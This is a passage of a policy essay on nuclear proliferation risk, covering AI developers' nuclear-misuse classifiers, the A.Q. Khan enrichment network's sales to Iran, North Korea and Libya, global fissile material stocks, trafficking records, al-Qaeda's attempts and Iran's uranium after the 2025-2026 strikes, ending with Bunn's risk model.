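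Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's warheads. The agency tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting and gave the company a list of warning signs it could use outside that setting. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, based on the list. In preliminary tests, it distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy. Once in use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

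Mistakes of that kind are hard to avoid, since almost everyone who asks about nuclear matters is a student, an engineer or someone reading the news. If one nuclear conversation in ten thousand were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, there would be about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and a person or another program would have to check them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework lists biological and chemical weapons among the risks the company tracks closely, but puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a category for further research. This lower priority makes sense if material is the barrier.

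Developers can also leave dangerous information out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum calls this approach promising but unproven. It would do little to stop a model from working out facts from ordinary physics and engineering. Lackner and Kara expect most of the responsibility to fall on the people who protect nuclear sites, partly because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Locks and guards protect uranium regardless of which model a thief has used.

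## The A.Q. Khan network: how enrichment technology was sold

A government that has no fissile material and no industry to make it can try to buy the industry. Between 1987 and 2003, A.Q. Khan and a group of mostly European businessmen sold enrichment machines, drawings and advice to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Specialists call such a group of suppliers and middlemen a proliferation network. The three countries' results are the best available evidence on whether money can replace a country's own engineers and factories.

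### A job in the Netherlands

Khan studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined a Dutch laboratory that worked under contract for the enrichment consortium Urenco. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005), Khan was visiting the consortium's plant at Almelo within a week. He had no clearance, but his employers had agreed to the visit. Late in 1974 he spent 16 unsupervised days translating documents about two German centrifuges into Dutch.

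By then he had offered his services to his own government. Pakistan had lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India in 1971, and India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. According to the BBC journalist Gordon Corera (2006), in *Shopping for Bombs*, the government told him to go back to his job and collect what he could. Dutch officials became suspicious, and in October 1975 his employer moved him away from enrichment. He left for Pakistan in December with copied drawings and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. (Khan and his supporters denied that he had stolen anything, and said he had simply learned a great deal.)

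The list of companies mattered as much as the drawings. In a passage reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Khan boasted that a country that "could not make sewing needles" had taken on one of the most difficult technologies by buying everything it needed. One of his Dutch suppliers claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A study reviewed in the same article blames weak export controls and the fatalism of Western suppliers, many of whom reasoned that if they did not sell, somebody else would. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s it had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

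Western governments had several chances to stop Khan. Laufer reports that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so they could keep watching him. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for espionage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had never received a proper summons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, but then needed the country as a base for resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. For years afterwards, Corera says, American administrations certified to Congress that Pakistan had no bomb when it was fairly obvious that it did.

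### From buying to selling

In the mid-1980s Pakistan began to replace its first centrifuges with a better model, which left Khan with spare machines and parts. He also reportedly started to order twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services thought he was still buying only for his own country.

Khan's suppliers had made money from Pakistan and wanted more customers abroad. In 1987 some of them met Iranian officials in a Dubai hotel room for the first sale that investigators know of. Khan was not there, and by Corera's account he received less than a quarter of the proceeds. Corera doubts that Khan sold the technology mainly for money, since he could have grown rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's own programme. He thinks Khan hated a system in which a few nuclear states told everyone else that they could not have the bomb. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the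 A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), give more weight to profit, but also cite pan-Islamic feeling and the same hostility to Western controls.

Earlier buyers had bought components one at a time from separate middlemen and had to work out how to assemble them. Khan's group offered parts, plans and technical advice together, in what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* (2005) calls a "one-stop shop". His laboratory printed colour brochures. Iran later showed inspectors a handwritten page from 1987 that lists a sample centrifuge, drawings for a "complete plant" and materials for 2,000 machines, according to the IAEA (2006). At an event summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing the Hype* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig pointed out that only governments had previously been able to give such help.

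Some of the network's offers did not lead to a sale. One of Khan's associates offered centrifuge designs to South Africa in 1989, but its government thought the price was too high. Egypt is also believed to have turned down an offer. Late in 1990, soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Khan offered Saddam Hussein's government a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, because Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample. The 1991 Gulf War ended the discussions. Inspectors learned of the offer from an Iraqi memo they found in 1995, but never determined whether the memo was authentic.

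### Iran and North Korea

Iran went to the network because governments would not sell to it. After the revolution of 1979, foreign companies did not fulfil contracts worth about $10 billion, and later attempts to buy reactors also failed. According to the IAEA's 2007 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions*, Iran explained that its officials decided in the mid-1980s to get enrichment technology on the black market. Corera puts the price of the first set of designs at about $3 million. Iran says it received only drawings and some parts from two dismantled machines, and that three researchers worked on them for the next six years.

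A bigger deal followed in 1993, and the network delivered the goods to Iran between 1994 and 1996. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of them. Albright and Hinderstein say the early deliveries included 500 machines of the older model, some of them retired from Pakistan's plant. The 500 machines could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. But the parts were so poor that in 1996 the network gave Iran drawings of the better model as compensation. Iran did not use the drawings until 2002 because, its officials said, it did not yet have the skills. It did not successfully test even the older model until the end of the 1990s, about twelve years after the first deal.

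After that, Iran progressed faster. In February 2003 inspectors visiting a site at Natanz found a hall with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. One inspector asked how Iran had managed it, and his escort said the information came from the internet. A British inspector who had worked at Urenco in the 1970s knew this was false, because he recognised the machines down to the millimetre. By November 2007 Iran had installed nearly 3,000 centrifuges.

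Outsiders know far less about Khan's dealings with North Korea. Pakistan began cooperating with it on missiles in 1992, and Khan, whose laboratory was adapting a North Korean missile, went there at least 13 times. Most accounts describe a swap of centrifuges for missile technology, though nobody outside the two governments has seen its terms. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), an article from the Royal United Services Institute in London, puts the delivery at about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment, around the year 2000. In 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern-looking hall that appeared to contain about 2,000 working centrifuges.

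### Libya's ten thousand machines

Libya was the network's most ambitious customer, but also the most reluctant to buy. Khan first offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984. The official who met him thought the work too demanding for Libya's industry and workforce, and the government declined. In 1991 it bought drawings and some parts, but later complained that the information had not been worth the price. United Nations sanctions then delayed the rest of the order. This account comes from the IAEA's final report on the programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Crail explains in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that Libya at first told inspectors its dealings with Khan began in 1995, and disclosed the earlier history only after members of the network had contradicted it. He notes that the omission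 did not hide any surviving weapons work.

Libya tried again in 1995. Two years later it received 20 complete machines of the older model and parts for 200 more. It got a single machine to work in October 2000, then began to assemble groups of 9, 19 and 64 linked machines. It had finished none of the groups by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons.

Meanwhile, Libya had placed a much larger order. After the network delivered two samples of the better model in September 2000, Libya asked for 5,000 more, then raised the order to 10,000, along with everything else a plant would need. Each machine has about a hundred different parts, so the order came to roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. The network also supplied a workshop for making more parts,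 about two tonnes of unenriched uranium, and papers on how to design and build a weapon, which reportedly came in bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner.

Sources disagree about the numbers. The Carnegie Endowment's summary gives 6,000 machines and the IAEA gives 10,000. The IAEA's figure is better supported, since its staff examined the equipment and the records of payments and shipping. Laufer says that Libya paid more than $100 million. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, recalled that when his agency confronted the Libyans with that figure, they said they had thought the price was $200 million. For one contract with a factory in Malaysia, Laufer gives $13 million and the Council on Foreign Relations gives $3.4 million. The smaller sum may cover only the four shipments that the factory admitted making.

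From December 2002, parts arrived in large quantities, but the rotating parts, which a centrifuge needs to enrich uranium, never came. A South African company had tried and failed to make the most difficult ones. Libya had spent $100 million or more and had crates of components, a few dozen older machines at most, and no enriched uranium. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had worked on the weapon papers, and judged that Libya could not make a weapon's components.

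### The *BBC China* and the confession

American and British intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, but they could not agree on how to close it. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, and after September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Officials considered sabotaging the Malaysian factory but decided not to. Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, forced Khan to retire from his laboratory in March 2001, partly because he suspected Khan of selling abroad, but the sales continued.

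On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German ship carrying cargo from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian officials took off five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts. They missed other parts, made in Turkey, which sailed on to Libya. The Libyans reported these the following March. The British and American governments were already negotiating with Colonel Gaddafi about his weapons. RUSI explains that the seizure let them show him how much they knew without revealing how they knew it. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its programme. It then opened its records, which led investigators to suppliers and middlemen in 13 countries.

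Pakistan could no longer protect Khan completely. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Musharraf that the United States would soon make its evidence public. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English, and took sole responsibility. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest, which a Pakistani court ended in 2009. Pakistan never let the IAEA question him in person, although it passed written questions on to him. He died in 2021.

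Most of his associates also received little or no punishment. By early 2005 Pakistan had detained many people and prosecuted none. Corera found that in earlier cases, businessmen convicted of dealing with Khan had typically served a year or two, which is a weak deterrent when a contract may be worth millions. Prosecutors had to prove that a supplier knew what a part was for, and much of their evidence came from intelligence agencies that did not want to share it. The German trial of Gotthard Lerch, one of Khan's most important associates, collapsed in 2006, and a second court convicted him only in 2008. A review of Corera's book in The Washington Post (2006) observed that treating Khan as simply evil can be reassuring, because it makes his crimes seem peculiar to him and lets people forget the flaws in the international system.

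### What Pakistan's government knew

Musharraf maintained that the nuclear programme had needed secrecy and full autonomy to succeed, and that Khan had abused both. His account has some merit. Khan ran his own laboratory from 1976 with little oversight, in bitter competition with Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. The weapon papers found in Libya even carry notes mocking the commission's chairman.

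But military officers from the laboratory travelled to North Korea with Khan, and many specialists did not believe that the army, which largely ran the country, had noticed nothing. Laufer records that in 1999 the government itself published an advertisement explaining how to apply to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Khan said that a former army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, had known about the exchange with North Korea, which Karamat denied. After his confession, Khan said at different times that he had had permission and that the network had acted without him. Neither he nor the government produced proof.

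David Albright, a former weapons inspector, and Corera both think official approval varied from sale to sale. Albright believes someone senior approved the transfers to North Korea, from which Pakistan got missiles, but nobody approved the sale to Libya or most of those to Iran. This fits what is known about who gained from each sale. Corera adds that officials may have told Khan to do whatever it took to get a missile without asking what he was giving in return.

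On either view, the network depended on a state. Its businessmen were private, but its designs, spare machines and technical experts came from a government laboratory that Pakistan had spent a decade building.

### How far the barrier fell

| | Iran | North Korea | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known deal | 1987 | Late 1990s | 1991 |
| Machines delivered | About 500 older ones | About two dozen | 20 older ones, parts for 200 more, two samples of the better model |
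| Made its own parts | Yes, slowly | Yes | No |
| Result | Nearly 3,000 machines by 2007 | About 2,000 machines by 2010 | One machine working in 2000, programme abandoned in 2003 |

Libya ordered far more than the other customers and achieved the least. North Korea, which seems to have received only samples, drawings and some equipment, did much better. The comparison is not entirely fair, since North Korea had run a reactor and a reprocessing plant for years, and Libya gave up only three years after placing its big order. Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have assembled the plant in another four or five years. That estimate looks optimistic, because Libya had not finished linking 64 machines and its suppliers could not make the most important part.

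Albright and Hinderstein also hold that Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. This is compatible with Kemp's history, which suggests that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge unaided, because Kemp is writing about what states are able to do, and Albright and Hinderstein about what Iran would have done. Iran assigned only three people to the problem for six years, far less effort than it was capable of. It might have managed alone if it had tried seriously, but it might never have done so if nobody had sold it a starting point.

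Libya's change of mind supports the same conclusion. In 1984 it turned Khan down because the work was too hard. In 2000 it ordered an entire plant, although its own industry was not much better, because the network now offered to do nearly all the work. The network may have had more effect on whether governments decided to try than on how well they did afterwards.

The sceptics have a strong case that the network's customers did poorly. RUSI describes second-hand machines, replacements for faulty goods, and customers who received equipment without the expertise to use it. Montgomery's *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005) found that none of the three had significantly shortened its programme, because they lacked the tacit knowledge to use what they had bought. That verdict was reasonable in 2005, but it looks less complete now that Iran and North Korea have both built thousands of machines, starting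 from designs that Khan sold them.

In his more recent essay, Montgomery adds that buying from a network was risky for the buyers. All three customers used the same kinds of parts, so an unusual order could give a programme away, and the discovery of one customer exposed the others. Knowledge of the machines also helped whoever sabotaged Iran's plant at Natanz with the Stuxnet computer virus. His conclusion that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation goes too far in Iran's case, since the plant survived both exposure and sabotage and kept growing for years. But none of the three customers got its first bomb from the network. North Korea's first test used its own plutonium, and Iran and Libya have never had a bomb.

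The Institute for Science and International Security argues that Iran and Libya needed Khan because export controls were at least partly successful. Without those controls, it says, they could have gone to established suppliers, none of which had exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. Iran's account of being refused by one country after another supports this. Khan could charge high prices for bad machines because his customers had no better supplier.

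### Controls since 2003

The main legal response was Resolution 1540, which the United Nations Security Council passed in April 2004. It requires every member state to make it a crime to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to keep effective controls on exports. The existing rules came mostly from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary group of about 40 exporting countries. Membership did not reliably prevent the trade, since companies made equipment for Libya in South Africa and Turkey, which belonged to the group, as well as in Malaysia, which did not. In May 2004 the group agreed that its members should also be able to refuse exports of goods not on any control list if they suspected that a weapons programme would use them.

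Albright and Hinderstein expected Resolution 1540 to work unevenly. Some developing countries disliked that the Security Council had imposed the requirements on them instead of letting them negotiate a treaty, and many lacked both the laws and the trained officials to carry them out. A rule that binds every country is better than one that binds only a group's members, but a smuggling network can still operate if even a few countries do not enforce it.

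President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, before the seizure at Taranto, as an agreement among 11 countries to stop and search ships and aircraft suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or the means to make them. More than 100 countries now support it. It has no headquarters or budget of its own, and it depends on good intelligence, as the parts left on board the *BBC China* showed. Its supporters often credit it with that seizure, though intelligence agencies had been following the network for about three years before the initiative began.

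RUSI knows of no comparable network in the twenty years after the seizure. Albright thinks such networks are rare because they are hard to organise, though in 2010 he warned that nobody was watching Khan's middle-ranking associates closely enough to stop them from starting again. Smaller networks that buy for a single country are common, and Iran and North Korea have both relied on their own. North Korea is the most likely future seller. It helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, and it needs the money. Its leaders would probably approve such sales, so other governments would at least know whom to hold responsible.

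### Why the customers were all states

Every customer investigators have identified was a government. They may have missed one, since the agencies listening to Khan's associates heard talk of another buyer and never identified it. Albright and Hinderstein report that members of the network were suspected of helping al-Qaeda, partly because Khan had visited Afghanistan, but Corera found no evidence of any sale or contact. The Pakistani scientists known to have met Osama bin Laden did not belong to Khan's network.

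Money alone does not explain why no armed group bought from Khan, since the Islamic State could later have paid Libya's $100 million out of a few weeks' income. But what Khan sold would have been of little use to it. When a newspaper reported in 2004 that Iran had received "weapons components" from the network, Kerr (2004), in *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology*, pointed out that the CIA document behind the story referred to centrifuge parts. These are neither weapons nor fissile material. To produce fissile material with them, a buyer still needed a safe site, a skilled workforce and several years. Even Libya, with oil money, a police force and its own territory, never got its plant running. The network brought a few more states closer to a bomb but did little to help armed groups get one.

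Information is the part of the network's stock most likely to outlast it. The IAEA was alarmed to find that much of it was in electronic form, including material on weapon design, and Corera reports that members of the network had been copying the designs onto CDs in Dubai since 2002. Nobody knows how many copies exist, and a group could keep one as easily as a government could. But drawings are only a start, and Iran took about twelve years to get from them to a working machine.

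## Theft, purchase and gift: the fear of nuclear terrorism

A group that steals fissile material, buys it from a thief or receives it from a government can skip the hard work of making it. The remaining protection comes from the guards on existing stocks, the small number of groups that have tried to get the material, and the difficulties a thief or buyer would still face after getting it.

The fear of nuclear terrorism is almost as old as the bomb. In 1946 a senator asked Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, whether three or four men could smuggle the parts of an atomic bomb into New York and destroy the city. "Of course it could be done," he replied, according to the Belfer Center's *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test*. Nobody has done it in the eighty years since, and specialists still disagree about whether that is because it is very hard, because governments have kept their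 fissile material secure, or because hardly anyone has tried.

### How much material there is

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, keeps the standard estimates. According to its *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU that had never been in a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. The plutonium amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities, and the HEU would amount to about 45,000 if it were all weapons-grade. The total is more than nine times the number of nuclear weapons in the world.

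About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU is in weapons or available for them, while most of the plutonium, 430 tonnes, is either civil or covered by a promise not to use it in weapons.

International inspectors see little of this. They cover about 8 tonnes of the HEU, less than 1 per cent, roughly half of it in countries without nuclear weapons and the rest in France. They cover 165 tonnes of the plutonium, or 29 per cent. The plutonium figure includes 15 tonnes in Russia that the United States has a right to monitor, though IPFM doubts that American inspectors still go there. For nearly everything else, outsiders have only the owner's word that none is missing. Regular outside checks would make it harder for a government to overlook a loss or keep quiet about one, though they would not stop a thief.

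### Fewer places, more plutonium

Since 1992, 32 countries and Taiwan have got rid of all their weapons-usable material. According to the National Academies, more than 7,000 kg has been removed from over 100 facilities, much of it HEU fuel from research reactors that went back to the United States or Russia. Another 22 countries still have at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material.

Seven tonnes is only about 0.4 per cent of the world's stock, but weight is a poor measure of what the removals achieved. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) assumes that a small number of groups make a small number of attempts. On that assumption, the risk does not rise in proportion to the amount of material or the number of sites. Thieves need only enough material for one bomb, and they will look for the site where they are most likely to succeed. Emptying one badly guarded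 site may therefore reduce the risk more than destroying tonnes of material at a well-guarded one.

Removing HEU from a country also protects against unforeseen events. Libya's last HEU left in 2009, two years before its government fell in a civil war, and Ukraine's left in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

Civil plutonium stocks, by contrast, grew by 51 tonnes in ten years, according to the National Academies. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) gives a total of about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, five tonnes more than a year earlier. Five tonnes is more than 600 significant quantities. France accounted for three of the five tonnes, because it separates plutonium from spent fuel faster than its reactors use it. Japan owns 44 tonnes but keeps less than nine at home, and the rest is in Britain and France. So most of the growth has been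 at a few large sites that already needed heavy protection, and it has created few new ones.

Two plans to dispose of surplus military plutonium have also ended. In May 2025 the United States stopped a programme to dilute and bury its surplus, and offered the material to industry instead. That October Russia formally left an agreement under which each country was to dispose of some of its surplus.

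NTI grades the security of nuclear material in 176 countries and areas. NTI (2026), the latest edition of its Nuclear Security Index, was published in September and found that conditions had deteriorated dramatically in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. The American score fell further than any country's had between two editions. NTI mainly blames the loss of independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supervises civil nuclear sites. In Russia's case it blames the production of more material and the end of international cooperation. Forty-seven countries have still not ratified the amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material.

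The index measures laws, institutions and policies, because outsiders cannot test the guards. A country's score can fall without its material becoming easier to steal, at least for some years. But the rules about insiders matter a good deal. NTI (2026) says in a companion article that employees, contractors or guards with legitimate access have played a part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or act of sabotage. Only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

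### What the police have found

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material has gone missing or been found where it should not be. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), which summarises the agency's latest factsheet, counts 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Most of the missing items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Only about 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material, a category that includes ordinary uranium. The agency links 359 incidents to trafficking or malicious use, and cannot tell whether another 1,120 were connected to either.

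Cases involving bomb material are much rarer. By 2019 the database held 290 incidents linked to trafficking or malicious use, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. The IAEA had earlier counted 18 confirmed cases of trafficking in HEU or plutonium between 1993 and 2004. The later figure is smaller although it covers more years, probably because the agency now sorts incidents differently. On either count, these cases make up well under 1 per cent of the database.

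Most of the amounts were a few grams, and the larger seizures date from the years just after the Soviet collapse. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* lists 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium that Russian police recovered in 1992 and 1.8 kg of less enriched material from 1993. In 1994 German police seized about 0.4 kg of plutonium at Munich airport, and Czech police found about 2.7 kg of HEU in Prague. Nobody has reported a seizure of a kilogram or more since. The Prague uranium, the largest of these seizures, was about a tenth of a significant quantity, and all four together come to less than a quarter of one.

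These figures cannot show how much the police missed. Suppose there have been 14 seizures. If the police catch half of all smugglers, another 14 got away, and if they catch a tenth, 126 did. The database would look the same in both cases. The amounts seized don't show how much was stolen either, since a thief with a large quantity might well offer a buyer a small sample first. In the 1992 Russian case, the plant had not noticed the loss before the arrest.

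The people who get caught are probably also the least competent. In Munich, the supposed buyers were undercover policemen, so the case shows that somebody could supply plutonium but not that any real customer wanted it. Governments report to the database voluntarily, and only 34 of its 145 member states reported anything in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Pashby (2026) reports in *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* that the factsheet leaves open whether trafficking or malicious use lay behind 86.6 per cent of all thefts. The agency says that nobody knows how many sales have succeeded.

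Most of the sellers who were caught had no plan, little money and little technical skill, and many appear to have taken the material before they had a buyer. In the past decade a few looked better organised. A group that wanted a bomb would probably have had to buy from several such people and avoid the police each time.

### Al-Qaeda

Bunn found between three and six known attempts by terrorists to get a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, in the fifteen years before 2006. The two groups that clearly wanted a bomb were al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, which never got beyond enquiries.

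Al-Qaeda's first known attempt to acquire nuclear material took place in Sudan in the early 1990s, when Osama bin Laden was living there. The 9/11 Commission reported that a former Sudanese official offered to sell the group weapons-grade uranium for $1.5 million. Al-Qaeda's representatives inspected a metal cylinder, and one of them thought he could confirm it was genuine. The group apparently paid, then discovered that the contents were worthless. It could afford purchases of this size, since the price was about 5 per cent of what it later spent in a year, but it had no one who could tell real bomb material from fake.

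Fraud of this kind is common. The IAEA's database includes cases in which criminals passed off ordinary material as radioactive to a buyer. A buyer cannot report a fake to the police, and the next seller may be an undercover officer. This gives some protection, because sellers with real material and genuine buyers have great difficulty finding each other. Nobody planned this barrier, and a well-connected group with a competent physicist could overcome part of it.

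In August 2001, a few weeks before the September 11 attacks, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, spent several days in Afghanistan with bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. Both men had worked for Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and by then ran an Islamic charity. Tenet, the former CIA director, writes in his memoirs that Mahmood told his hosts the hardest part of making a bomb would be getting fissile material, and that bin Laden asked what would follow if al-Qaeda already had it.

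It is unclear whether this was a boast, a bluff or a hypothetical question. By some accounts, bin Laden believed that an Uzbek militant group could supply material, and Mahmood told him that what they described would not produce a nuclear explosion. American forces later searched al-Qaeda's camps and houses in Afghanistan, and nobody has reported finding any HEU or plutonium there. Mahmood's experience was in reactors and in producing material, so he was not the adviser a group with stolen uranium would have needed most. Pakistan detained both men that autumn and released them without trial.

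Al-Qaeda was still interested in nuclear weapons in 2003, when bin Laden obtained a ruling from a radical Saudi cleric that using a nuclear bomb against American civilians would be permissible, according to *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn and Wier, 2005). The same article describes a Russian businessman who was offering $750,000 for stolen plutonium at about that time, on behalf of a client who was never publicly identified. Bunn thinks that terrorists may have been behind the offer.

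As far as anyone knows, al-Qaeda never got past the first obstacle. It had motive and money for a decade, and a safe base in Afghanistan for five years. But it lost that base within three months of the meeting with Mahmood, so we cannot tell from its record what it would have achieved with another ten years there. It also had success with ordinary explosives and aircraft, and spent most of its effort on those attacks.

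### A gift from a government

A government could solve all of a terrorist group's supply problems by giving it a finished weapon. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American leaders worried a great deal that a hostile state might use terrorists in this way to attack without facing retaliation.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press examined this idea in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). It depends on the attack remaining anonymous, so they looked at how often investigators had identified the attackers in a decade of terrorist incidents. Investigators had done so for about three-quarters of attacks worldwide that killed at least a hundred people, and for 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Identifying the group's sponsor would usually be easy too, since few states sponsor terrorists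 and most sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors. A government that gave away a bomb would therefore run nearly the same risk as one that fired it, and would no longer control when or where it went off.

This is a strong argument against a deliberate gift by a government that wants to survive. Bunn, who has generally taken the danger of nuclear terrorism more seriously than most, also considers such a gift extremely unlikely in almost any circumstances. The argument does not apply to an official who acts without permission, or to a government that expects to be overthrown anyway. Investigators also might not discover a transfer before an attack, since they took about fifteen years to expose Khan's first sale to Iran.

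Lieber and Press wrote in 2013 that Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. That has changed, because Iran, which supports Hezbollah and several other armed groups, has since produced a large quantity of HEU.

### Iran's uranium

By June 2025 Iran had made about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 264 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. The stockpile is less than 0.04 per cent of the world's HEU, but it worries specialists more than most of the rest because no outsider has checked it since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month.

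According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in March that a little over 200 kg was probably underground at Isfahan. The strikes may have destroyed some of the rest, or it may still be at the other damaged sites. Iran may also have moved some. During the bombing, it told the agency that it had taken special measures to protect its material, but didn't say what they were.

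On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. President Trump said one of his aims was to prevent an Iranian bomb, and he talked about sending troops to seize the uranium. American officials told reporters in March that they were watching the Isfahan site and expected to notice any attempt to move the material there.

Diplomacy has not restored inspections. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council. Russia and China both voted against, and either can veto any action by the Council. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible, and its president said Iran would accept verification only as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA's next report, on 13 November, recorded no progress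 at any of the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared another enrichment plant the day before the 2025 war began, and that the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

The main danger is that Iran itself will use the uranium for a bomb. In March the Arms Control Association judged the risk of nuclear terrorism to be low. A terrorist group would have trouble reaching the material and would probably lack the facilities to enrich it further and convert it into a form usable in a weapon. But the association expected the risk of theft to rise if the government collapsed or the war caused serious disorder. Iranian scientists might then also sell their skills.

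The Soviet collapse supports that view. Atomic Archive lists 17 confirmed cases involving bomb material between 1993 and 2001, and more than half occurred in the first three years. Iran has far less material than the Soviet Union had, in far fewer places, and several intelligence services are watching it. But the Soviet successor states let American experts help secure their sites, which Iran would be unlikely to do after two wars. Iran's government had not collapsed by the autumn, and its president spoke at the United Nations in September.

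Bombing Iran's enrichment plants has made it harder for the country to produce more material, but it has also left the world knowing less about the material that already exists. If somebody offered a few kilograms of Iranian uranium for sale, the IAEA would have no complete list of Iran's stock to check it against.

### Forecasts

The best-known warning came from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) he wrote that on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was "more likely than not", but none occurred in that time.

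Allison could reply that the path changed. Between 2005 and 2013, 14 countries and Taiwan gave up the last of their weapons-usable material, partly because of warnings like his. This is a fair point, but it makes his forecast very hard to test, because an attack would have proved him right and the lack of one can be credited to his advice.

In 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published a poll of security experts, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). On average, the experts put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at 16.4 per cent within five years and 29.2 per cent within ten, CBS News reported. The median for five years was 10 per cent, according to *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (Acronym Institute, 2005), so high estimates from a minority of respondents had raised the average.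 The question covered attacks by governments as well as by terrorists, though most of the experts thought terrorists more likely to be responsible.

The physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told Congress in 2007 that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year, which compounds to 89 per cent over ten years. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, thought the true figure was about a tenth of that because fissile material is so hard to get. Experts had overestimated nuclear dangers before. In 1958, according to the Cato Institute, the National Planning Association predicted a rapid rise in the number of nuclear powers by the mid-1960s.

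Matthew Bunn's model is more useful than a bare forecast because anyone can see where its answer comes from and change the inputs. His example starts with two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. That makes 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt follows one of four routes, and each route has its own chance of producing material:

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
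|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| A government | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so one attempt in five gets material. Bunn then assumes a 40 per cent chance that the group can turn the material into a working bomb and a 70 per cent chance that it can deliver and explode the bomb. The chance that an attempt ends in an attack is therefore 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. The chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 per cent, and over ten years it is 29 per cent. This matches the average in Lugar's poll, which Bunn says is a coincidence.

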